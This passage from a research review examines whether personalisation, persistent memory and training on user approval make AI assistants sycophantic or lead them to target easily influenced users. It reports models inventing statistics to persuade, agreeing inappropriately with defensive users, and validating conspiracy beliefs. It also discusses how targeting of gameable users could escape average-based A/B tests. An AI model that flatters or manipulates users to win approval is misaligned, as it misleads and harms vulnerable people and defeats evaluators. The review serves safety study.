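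The fourth kind combined the last two, using three copies of the model that exchanged messages the participant couldn't see. In one case, the first copy wrote that the participant was a teacher with a master's degree who probably valued diverse perspectives and might fear censorship. The second supplied a survey in which 62% of social media users supposedly said that moderation leads to healthier discussion. The third wrote the reply, which described moderation as a way to let everyone be heard and cited the 62% figure.

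This combined method had a 51% chance of moving people in the intended direction, compared with 32% for an argument written by a person. The comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of personal details, because the method also used invented statistics, a back-and-forth debate and three copies of the model working together. Any of these could have produced the difference.

The difference is also very uncertain. With 33 people, 51% is about 17 and 32% is 10 or 11. If we treat the two groups as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +42 percentage points. Comparing the same people under both conditions could narrow it somewhat. The trial also included debates with personal details alone and with no special strategy, but a comparison of this size would reliably detect only a gap of roughly 33 percentage points or more.

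The much larger trial by Hackenburg and colleagues also casts some doubt on whether invented statistics make a model more persuasive. A large Llama model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than when it was told to use facts and evidence. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this wasn't a strong test of outright fabrication.

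### Why the results differ

The trials may disagree less than they seem to. The debate trial's corrected interval includes both a large benefit from personal facts and one as small as the 0.43 points in the UK experiments, because the trial was too small to tell them apart.

If GPT-4 did gain more in the debates, one likely reason is that it wrote at most six sentences in each, so much depended on which points it chose. Salvi and colleagues found no real difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without facts about its opponent, and suspect that it used the facts to choose which issues to raise. A model that can write at length has less need to choose because it can cover more issues.

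Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, show how much length matters. They compared several models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, but didn't test the effect of giving a model personal facts. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points, and by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies. The advantage vanished when the researchers made the models write at human length and speed, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

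The researchers offer several explanations for why making many claims is persuasive. One is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. They can't tell from their data whether this is right. If it is, a long answer has the same effect as tailoring because it includes many arguments, so the model doesn't have to pick the one that suits the person.

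Suppose, with invented numbers, that each argument has a 10% chance of convincing a given person, and that using personal facts raises this to 20%. With three arguments, the chance that at least one convinces them rises from 27% to 49%. With 37 arguments, the chance is already 98% without personal facts, so adding them can hardly raise it.

Space can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages and still found no significant gain. The gain also depends on what the tailored message is compared with. In a 2023 study that Timm and colleagues cite, Tappin and colleagues found that choosing messages by a few demographic facts was 70% more effective than sending everyone the single best message. GPT-4 can write a good argument for most people without being told who they are, so there is less to gain from tailoring than when a campaign has a fixed set of messages.

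People reveal things about themselves in conversation even when the model has no prior information about them. Someone who explains why they oppose a policy gives the model its most useful information. The 0.43 points therefore measure what extra personal information adds to a conversation, not everything a model gains by responding to an individual. Such responses may explain part of conversation's advantage over a written message, although conversations also contain more information.

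It is less clear how much assistants adapt to users without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations between users and five models, and had one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the persuasive techniques in the replies. The mix of techniques changed considerably with the topic but very little between 15 styles of user response, such as asking for facts or arguing back. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. Users who vented their emotions also received somewhat more of it. The study used simulated users and didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, but it suggests that these models adapt more to the topic than to the user.

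The choice of facts probably matters, but the number of facts doesn't explain the results. Salvi and colleagues supplied six demographic facts. The UK experiments supplied people's opinions, their reasons and, in some cases, nine further facts, and found a small gain. Personality may be more useful than demographics because it suggests how to phrase a message as well as what to mention.

In the debate trial, GPT-4 with facts about the participant was clearly more persuasive than human opponents on topics where people had weak or moderate opinions. On topics with the strongest opinions, its estimated advantage was 64%, but the interval ran from −15% to +216%, which is too wide to show that strong opinions make tailoring harder. This comparison also combines the effect of the facts with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human.

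### Tailoring to everyone and choosing whom to influence

All of these trials measure the benefit of tailoring a message to every recipient. A model that targets would instead try to influence some people and treat the rest properly. None of the trials let the model make that choice, so the size of the average gain doesn't settle whether targeting works.

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that personal information makes a model 20 points more persuasive with 2% of people and only 0.03 points more persuasive with everyone else. The average gain would be 0.43 points, the same as in the UK experiments. The effect on the 2% would also be hard to detect from the spread of opinion changes, because a standard deviation of 20 points without the information would rise only to about 20.2 with it.

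A large average gain in persuasiveness could come from an equal gain with every user. If personal facts made a model nine points more persuasive with everyone, that would be a serious concern, but there would be no reason for the model to single anyone out.

What makes targeting worthwhile is that different users call for different actions. We can write the average benefit of knowing which kind of user is present as

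*V* = average of the best reward for each user − best average reward from treating everyone alike.

If the same answer is best for everyone, *V* is zero, however persuasive that answer is. The UK experiments may be close to this case, since giving plenty of facts and evidence seems to have worked well with most people. In approval training, the best answer for one user can be the opposite of the best answer for the next, as when one smoker rewards encouragement to hold out and the other rewards permission to smoke.

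Even then, *V* can look very small. In the invented example with 2% gameable users, recognising all of them raised the average rating by only 0.10, or about 1% of the rating scale. That is similar to the gains from personal information in the UK experiments. This increase would look negligible in a trial that reported only the average, although it came entirely from large gains with the gameable users.

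The trials also don't penalize a model for trying to persuade someone who won't change their mind, so it has no reason to be selective. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. Persuading people didn't seem to lower their approval of the AI much either. When it asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, they gave more money than they did to professional fundraisers and found the AI more enjoyable to talk to. But if most users would rate harmful encouragement badly, a model has to identify which users to offer it to.

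## What does persistent memory add?

Persistent memory could help a model identify users who reward flattery, because it carries what they reveal in one conversation into the next. Four studies published in 2026 found that stored information about a user makes most models more likely to agree with that user when the model shouldn't. But the stored notes mostly described people's lives and opinions, and none of the studies varied only whether the notes suggested that the user was easy to influence. So there is good evidence that memory can make sycophancy worse, but little evidence on whether it helps a model tell which users are easy to influence.

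### How an assistant remembers

Talking to an assistant doesn't change the language model behind it. Instead, the product keeps notes outside the model and adds them to its input later. It can do this in four steps:

1. It saves facts, either because the user asked it to or because software judged them useful.
2. It summarises past chats into a short description of the user.
3. It searches old conversations for passages that resemble the new message.
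4. It puts the notes, the summary or the passages into the model's input, before the new message.

Not every product uses all four steps. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions outsiders have extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that these assistants usually add a fixed set of notes at the start of each conversation. If a user asks whether one cigarette would matter, the model's input might begin with the company's instructions, followed by the note "has been trying to quit since January" and then the question.

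OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two memory settings in ChatGPT. One covers details the user has explicitly asked it to remember. The other lets it use information from past chats, so a remark about liking Thai food may affect a later lunch suggestion. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* explains that a background process called "dreaming" picks out useful information from the chat history. By OpenAI's own measurements, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026.

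Anthropic gave all Claude users persistent memory in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory*. On 25 August it extended this memory to Cowork, its tool for carrying out tasks, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026). Memory is on by default for individual users. Those on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their old chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. People who switch from another assistant can import their stored memory.

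Users can see and change much of what these products store. ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary, delete saved memories and switch memory off. But the summary may not include everything ChatGPT can draw on, according to AI Toolbox's *How to manage ChatGPT memory*, a third-party guide that its publisher checked against OpenAI's help pages in September 2026. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* warns that deleting a chat may leave behind a memory that came from it. Claude users can edit, pause or erase their memories, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. Both products offer temporary chats that add nothing to memory, though ChatGPT's can still use existing memories unless the user turns this off.

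By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*. Users can allow these, but Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists some facts that Claude won't store even then, such as criminal history and immigration status. A note such as "likes reassurance before making a decision" doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, though it might be the most useful note for winning a user's approval.

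### How memory could make targeting easier

Memory lets weak cues accumulate over months. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and that each cue is twice as common among them as among everyone else. One cue raises the chance that a user is gameable from 2% to only about 4%. Six independent cues raise it to about 57%, just above the 55% that made harmful encouragement worthwhile in the smokers example.

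However, real cues are rarely independent. Six requests for reassurance during one bad week may be little more informative than one. Contrary evidence, such as a user's thanks for blunt criticism, lowers the estimate of how easily that user is influenced. In Park and colleagues' prediction tests, giving a model more of a person's history sometimes made its predictions worse.

A summary might also make explicit a trait that is only implicit in conversation. If someone has asked many times whether a decision was right and has argued with every doubt, a summary could reduce this to "seeks validation and dislikes being contradicted", and the model would no longer need to work out the pattern from the chats. That description is close to the character traits that Williams and colleagues put in their simulated users' profiles.

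But automatic summaries are often wrong about real people. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had people check 1,983 personal attributes that a Llama model had extracted from conversations. The share judged problematic was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. The most common fault among doubtful cases was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. The model also sometimes mistook the content of a task, such as the five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter, for a fact about the user.

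An inaccurate note can still be a cue to how a user will rate flattery, but it becomes less predictive when it overgeneralises. If a summary labels everyone who once asked for comfort "validation-seeking", the label will cover many people who would rate flattery badly. Some of them could get flattering answers for months because they asked for comfort once.

Memory also makes the cue available from the first message. Without memory, a model may need to try a little praise and see how the user reacts, which is impossible if the user asks one question and leaves. With a stored profile, the model can use what it learned from the user's reactions in earlier conversations.

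Memory also connects a person's later ratings to their earlier behaviour. If the same notes about a smoker accompany his ratings in March, April and May, the model has several examples from which it could learn to link those notes to a preference for being told that smoking is fine. Companies generally train one model for everybody, so the model would learn how people with such notes tend to rate answers, and could apply this to new users with similar notes. This requires the notes to be in the input during training. OpenAI says in *Your Year with ChatGPT* that it may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user's settings allow it. Such training is therefore possible, but the statement doesn't establish that OpenAI includes memories in the input when it trains on ratings.

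Memory isn't necessary for targeting, because Williams and colleagues' model learned to find gameable users from their messages alone. Memory probably matters most when single conversations are short or reveal little.

### What a profile does to a model's answers

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how 14 models use personal information without further training. The test messages came from 953 fictional people, each with a one-paragraph profile and a long conversation history. The researchers used 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with something it shouldn't, such as a false belief or an inflated view of the user's abilities.

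A Gemini model rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. It used notes on how well the evidence supported the user's claim to decide whether the agreement was inappropriate. Its verdict matched the majority verdict of human annotators on 92% of the 299 answers checked.

The researchers compared 13 conditions, which varied the profile and the conversation that came before the message. Some conversations were about personal matters, while others contained only maths, science and coding questions. Each was about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The table shows how inappropriate agreement changed in seven of the conditions, compared with giving the model the message alone.

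| What the model received before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.35 |
| A technical conversation | −1.45 |
| The user's own conversation | +1.70 |
| A very different person's conversation | +2.2 |
| The user's own profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| The user's own profile, then their own conversation | +3.53 |

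When the user's own profile came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. With another person's profile, the average change was too small to distinguish from zero, so the effect doesn't come from just any description of a person.

The matching profile may have worked because it was relevant to the claim. The researchers wrote each message to suit a particular person, and chose the mismatched profile to differ as much as possible from that person in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. Suppose a nurse makes a doubtful claim about medicine. A profile that mentions her career might make the claim seem better founded, but a profile of a young farmer wouldn't. A model could therefore agree more because of her expertise, rather than because of any sign that she wants agreement.

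By contrast, another person's conversations raised inappropriate agreement slightly more than the user's own did. Mixing in about 10% personal conversation had roughly the same effect as mixing in 50%. Personal conversation seems to make models more agreeable no matter whose it is. That is a worrying form of sycophancy, but it doesn't give a model a way to tell one user from another.

The profile had less effect when a conversation came between it and the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the distance may weaken its influence, or that a personal conversation may already give much of the same information. Since assistants usually insert their notes before the first message, a stored profile may have the most influence at the start of a new chat.

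The study found a larger difference between users who seemed closed to disagreement and users who invited criticism, even without memory. When they had no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who were defensive, wanted validation or treated the matter as settled, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who invited criticism. So messages that signal a wish for agreement tend to get more of it, even from models that weren't trained for this experiment. But part of the gap is innocent, since a model that criticises a claim when asked to is just following the user's request.

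The profile had almost the same effect for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes claims (6.94 points), so the models didn't rely on it less when mistakes mattered more. The researchers acknowledge that these figures probably overstate the effect with real users, because the fictional people expressed their preferences more clearly and consistently than real people do.

### Two weeks of real conversations

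In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 students at US colleges sent their everyday questions to a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for about two weeks. Each student sent 90 queries on average, and the researchers condensed each student's chats into a memory profile.

The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The models answered with no context, after one of the students' full conversations, or with a student's memory profile. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

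| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile raised sycophancy much more than the conversations it came from did. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and a model might treat that instruction as a request to be supportive, whatever the profile contains. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user.

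Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, but its results are harder to trust because the researchers had to leave out the 38% of the students' conversations after which it produced nonsense. Some models also became more sycophantic after conversations that contained nothing about the user, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini, that was most of the effect that real conversations had.

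If models were singling out particular people, the increase should depend on who the user was. The study found no sign of this. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini describe each student's personality, and the students rated the descriptions for accuracy. Neither the accuracy of the description nor the student's gender or politics was significantly linked to more sycophantic advice. But with only 38 students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and it didn't measure how much each student enjoyed flattery.

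The results for politics were different. The two models also explained policies on ten subjects, such as abortion and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. Having the conversation didn't by itself bring the explanations closer, but they did come closer when the model understood the student's politics well. Each step up in rated understanding brought them closer by 0.20 points on a four-point scale with Claude, and by 0.12 with GPT 4.1 Mini. This shows the models fitting explanations to a student's views, which is different from picking out students who are easy to influence.

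### When stored beliefs distort an answer

PersistBench tests whether a stored belief changes an answer that ought to be objective. In an invented example, the model's memory includes a note that a manager trusts intuition over data, and the manager asks how companies should choose between job candidates. A good answer would describe what the evidence supports, even if it contradicts the manager's belief.

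Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 such cases, each with 4 to 16 stored notes. The median failure rate was 97.8%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%, and three models failed every case. When the researchers removed the notes, failures fell substantially.

These rates are so high partly because of how the researchers chose and scored the cases. They used a search program to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that also worked on other models. They then generated three answers to each question and counted the case as a failure if any of them was bad. If the three answers to each question were independent, a failure rate of 59% would mean that at least 26% of GPT-5.2's individual answers were bad. The median of 97.8% would correspond to at least 72%. These are still poor results, but they describe unusually difficult cases rather than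 typical use.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for sycophancy and other ways personalisation can go too far. It also measures whether a model mentions personal details that have nothing to do with the question and whether it repeats itself. The benchmark has 1,700 items based on long conversations involving 20 people.

The sycophancy items cover false facts, moral or social dilemmas in which the model might take the user's side, and memories of things that never happened. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. On false facts, GPT-4o mini scored 81.0 without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with four memory systems. On dilemmas, its score fell from 83.4 to between 43.4 and 51.0.

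Hu and colleagues found that more elaborate memory systems generally did worse than simple retrieval of old passages. For GPT-4o mini, this was mainly because the elaborate systems led to more irrelevant personal references. Its score on false facts was about as bad with simple retrieval as with the elaborate ones.

Scores may have dropped because the memory systems retrieved notes even when the question had nothing to do with the user. The models' attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the input feeds into the calculation, were more than twice as high per token for the notes as for the question. High attention doesn't prove that a note changed the answer, but it is consistent with the drop in scores.

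All four studies show that personal information can make many models less willing to contradict a user. The size of the effect ranges from an average of 7 points in the Meta study to near-universal failure in PersistBench. Much of this variation comes from the choice of questions, the scoring and whether the models were told to personalise their answers. None of these figures is an estimate of how often memory distorts answers for the public.

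The studies also differ on whether information has to be about the user to increase sycophancy. In Jain and colleagues' study, unrelated conversations involving general factual questions and writing tasks made some models more sycophantic. In the Meta study, conversations about maths and coding made models slightly less sycophantic. The questions that followed also differed, and a request for advice about a quarrel leaves more room for sympathy than a false factual claim does.

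### Changing one sentence in the profile

The clearest test for targeting would use two user profiles with the same age, job, interests and opinions that differ in only one sentence. One profile could say that the user "usually follows the assistant's suggestions without checking them", and the other that the user "usually checks the assistant's suggestions before following them". Researchers would then send the model the same message with each profile and compare how often it gave a harmful or unduly flattering answer.

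Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison with their trained model, and the character traits alone were enough to change its behaviour. But they had trained it on profiles in which such traits identified the gameable users. The open questions are how ordinary assistants respond to the sentence and whether training on real people's ratings changes that response.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest to this in an additional analysis, in which two language models scored each profile for how strongly the person seemed to want agreement. Showing the model a profile raised the odds of inappropriate agreement slightly more for people with higher scores, by about 7% for each standard deviation. If inappropriate agreement started at 20%, a profile with an average score would raise it to about 28%, and one with a score two standard deviations above average would raise it to about 31%.

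The analysis can't show that the wish for agreement caused even this difference, because the profiles also differed in other ways and the researchers had used them to write the messages. When the model saw no profile, people with higher scores received slightly less inappropriate agreement, which must reflect differences in their messages. When it saw the profile, the link between score and agreement was close to zero. The researchers treat the result as a reason for further study.

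The experiment wouldn't need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 23%, researchers would need about 2,900 answers for each version of the profile, fewer than the number of messages in the Meta study. Choosing the sentence would be harder. If it were "Prefers to be agreed with", a model might only be following it as a stated preference. A description of past behaviour would partly avoid this problem.

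The sentence would also have to distinguish a gameable user from a persuadable one, because a model might respond to only one of these traits. "Gives high ratings to answers that support her plans" would suggest that a user is gameable, and "Often changes her mind after talking to the assistant" would suggest that she is persuadable.

The model might even become more careful with a user who seems gullible, as Williams and colleagues suspected their model had. Researchers would need to run the test before and after approval training. If a model protected users who seem easily led before the training and flattered them afterward, the training probably caused the change.

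Researchers would also need to check whether real memory systems ever write such a sentence. They could recruit people, measure how each one rates flattering and honest answers, and let an assistant build profiles from their ordinary chats. If the profiles of people who reward flattery looked like everyone else's, a model would have little to act on, even if it responded strongly to the sentence in the experiment.

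## Do real ratings and deployed assistants show the pattern?

Real ratings and conversations show only part of the pattern. An OpenAI update that trained ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model flatter people in general. In collections of human ratings, people slightly prefer agreeable answers, and this preference is often stronger when the user seems closed to disagreement. Many commercial models also agree more with such users. But none of these findings shows that training on ratings made a deployed model treat susceptible users worse.

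### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

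The update combined several changes, including more recent data and new ways of using feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 1 point. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer wins by half a point. With the same scores, the flattering answer earns more reward whenever user ratings make up more than 40% of the total.

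OpenAI's two accounts of the episode differ on how new the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it already used them to teach its models, and blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it describes them as an additional reward signal that came with the update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but it doesn't explain this in either account.

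User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test that gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they use it. These users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users.

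An A/B test could also favour a model that targets gameable users. In the invented example with 2% gameable users, targeting them raised the average rating by 0.10 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 6,300 ratings of each model would give the company an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The company would see a small improvement and no sign of harm, unless it analysed different kinds of user separately.

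The episode isn't evidence of targeting, because the flattery was general enough for OpenAI to notice within days. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

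Other companies use feedback too. Meta trained a chatbot on predicted heart emojis, as Han and colleagues described, but chose not to train its social chatbots directly on predicted thumbs ratings. Anthropic collects thumbs ratings from Claude's users. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, write that human feedback is still central to training assistants, alongside synthetic data based on written principles. Their statement is about the field, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic trains Claude on users' thumbs ratings.

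### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

The Meta study of sycophancy and memory also examined the ratings themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took examples from three public collections in which people had chosen between answers:

- HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers working for Anthropic picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request
- Chatbot Arena, in which users of a public website vote on answers that usually come from two different models
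- Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries chose from four answers

The researchers kept 41,783 examples in which the user made a claim, and had a Gemini model score each answer on the seven-step scale from their memory experiments. They then checked how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (percentage points) |
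|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap is the second column minus the fourth. If we leave out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

Much of this preference is reasonable, because people who are right have good reason to prefer an answer that confirms it. When users made a correct factual claim, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, by 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points respectively.

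Preferred answers were also less likely to contradict a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena this difference was 4.1 points, about twice the difference for inappropriate agreement. So some of the apparent preference for agreeable answers is a dislike of answers that wrongly correct the user.

These results weaken the simple explanation that ratings teach models to flatter because people like flattery. A model that learned exactly what these people preferred would mostly learn to agree with users who are right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model might instead learn the cruder rule that agreement is rewarded, and apply it to users who are wrong.

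The simple story fits quarrels and moral questions in Chatbot Arena better. When users there made a false claim of this kind, the gap was 23.4 points, larger than for correct factual claims. The gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to approval training, because its voters are ordinary users rather than paid annotators. The 23.4-point figure may be imprecise, since the researchers reported any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group of about 100 would have a margin of error of about 14 points. But the gap for contested moral claims in Chatbot Arena was also large, at 19.6 points.

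People weren't consistently more cautious when mistaken agreement could do more harm. In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

### Does the preference depend on the user?

Approval training can teach targeting only if some users reward agreement more than others and their messages show which users do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had the grader judge how open each user seemed to disagreement, using signs such as defensiveness or an invitation to criticise. The table shows the gap in favour of agreeable answers for several groups.

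| Claim and user's openness | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claim, low openness | +21.8 | +8.6 | +19.3 |
| Correct claim, high openness | +13.4 | +3.2 | +13.9 |
| Contested claim, low openness | +18.8 | +6.2 | +19.5 |
| Contested claim, medium openness | +6.0 | +11.6 | +11.7 |
| Unverifiable claim, low openness | +17.2 | −1.4 | +5.6 |
| Unverifiable claim, high openness | +5.3 | −0.9 | +8.4 |

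In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was stronger with less open users for all three kinds of claim. The same was true for correct claims in the other collections, but results for contested and unverifiable claims were mixed. The preference was stronger with less open users in six of the nine comparisons.

This is evidence that what wins approval depends on the user, and that the user's message contains a cue to what will win it. But in most of these groups, people preferred the more agreeable answer whether or not the user seemed open. Such ratings encourage a model to be agreeable with everyone, and perhaps a little more so with some. To teach a model to flatter some users and be honest with the rest, raters would have to prefer different answers for different users.

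Chatbot Arena also provides the best hint of such a reversal. When users with high openness made false claims, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often, by 3.5 points. Across all users, the preference for agreement was strongest when the false claims were about moral questions and quarrels. The two results cover different mixtures of claims, so they don't show that openness caused the difference.

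Each judgement of openness also describes a single message rather than a person. The study doesn't follow individuals across conversations, so it can't show whether someone who seemed defensive would usually reward agreement or was having a bad day. And people who sound defensive may be asking about different things than people who sound open. Someone defending their part in a breakup might want sympathy that they wouldn't want when asking about a spreadsheet.

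The researchers didn't train a model on these preferences, so they can't say how much effect such small gaps would have. In a separate experiment, they trained a small Llama model on scores from another language model, which judged answers by written criteria for values such as supportiveness. Each of the 20 values had one set of criteria that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

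After 10 training steps, models trained on the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points and in the same direction for all 20 values. A small bias in the reward can therefore grow during training. However, the researchers had picked values likely to produce this result, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

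This experiment also shows that a model can become more sycophantic without any user ratings. If a deployed assistant flatters people, its developer's own scoring criteria could be the cause.

### How commercial models treat less open users

Without a stored profile, the 14 models in the Meta study agreed inappropriately with an average of 34.2% of messages from the least open users and 14.0% from the most open ones, but the models differed greatly.

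| Model | Inappropriate agreement, low openness | High openness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 36.3% |
| Grok-4 | 65.9% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 29.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.5% | 4.1% |

GPT-5.2 was among the less sycophantic models, but it agreed inappropriately about six times as often with less open users as with more open ones. The four Claude models rarely agreed inappropriately with anyone, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so slightly more often with open users. This suggests that a commercial model can avoid giving in to defensive users.

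Most of these models answer differently depending on how the user comes across, but that doesn't prove targeting. The researchers generated different messages for each level of openness instead of rewriting the same message in an open and a defensive tone. They balanced the messages for topic and stakes, but the claims in them may still have differed in how easy they were to challenge.

Sounding defensive is also different from being gameable. Some people argue with every criticism but are grateful for it later, while others politely ask for an honest opinion and then give it a thumbs-down. The study doesn't include ratings from the fictional users who sent the messages, so it can't distinguish between these two groups.

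Even if less open users are more gameable on average, the models might have learned to agree with them from something other than ratings. People often soften criticism for someone who is upset, and a model could learn this from human writing before any approval training.

Models can also adapt to whoever is asking without judging how susceptible that person is. *When the market asks no price* describes ELEPHANT, a test of whether models protect a user's self-image. Models in this test affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. If both people in a quarrel ask such a model who is right, it may tell each of them that they are, because its answer depends on the user's side of the story.

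### Vulnerable users in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant. They call this disempowerment "potential" because they could rarely tell from a conversation whether the person had been harmed.

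One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the rest. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one step of a human rating on a four-step scale. The researchers read summaries of groups of conversations and did not see individual users' messages.

Only about 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, usually because Claude validated what the user already believed. In some, it agreed that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against the user. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

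The study also rated how vulnerable users seemed. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential rose with vulnerability, which resembles the worrying pattern.

But Claude may not have treated vulnerable people differently. They may have asked for different things, and Sharma and colleagues found that users commonly sought validation and built on it. Also, one model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment potential from the same conversation. If a user describes an imaginary conspiracy and Claude agrees, the belief can count as a sign of vulnerability and the agreement as a distortion of reality. Some of the association could come from how the researchers measured it.

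The ratings come from a separate set of conversations, on which Claude users gave feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential at a higher rate than the baseline, and this held for all three kinds of potential. This is direct evidence from a deployed assistant that users can approve of answers that may harm them.

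This doesn't show that the approval came from vulnerable users, or that they approved because of the harmful part of the answer. The subject of the conversation could explain some of the difference. Suppose that 80% of rated conversations are technical and get a thumbs-up 70% of the time, while the other 20% are personal and get one 90% of the time. The overall rate is 74%. If nearly all the conversations with disempowerment potential are personal, they could get a thumbs-up about 90% of the time, the same rate as other personal conversations.

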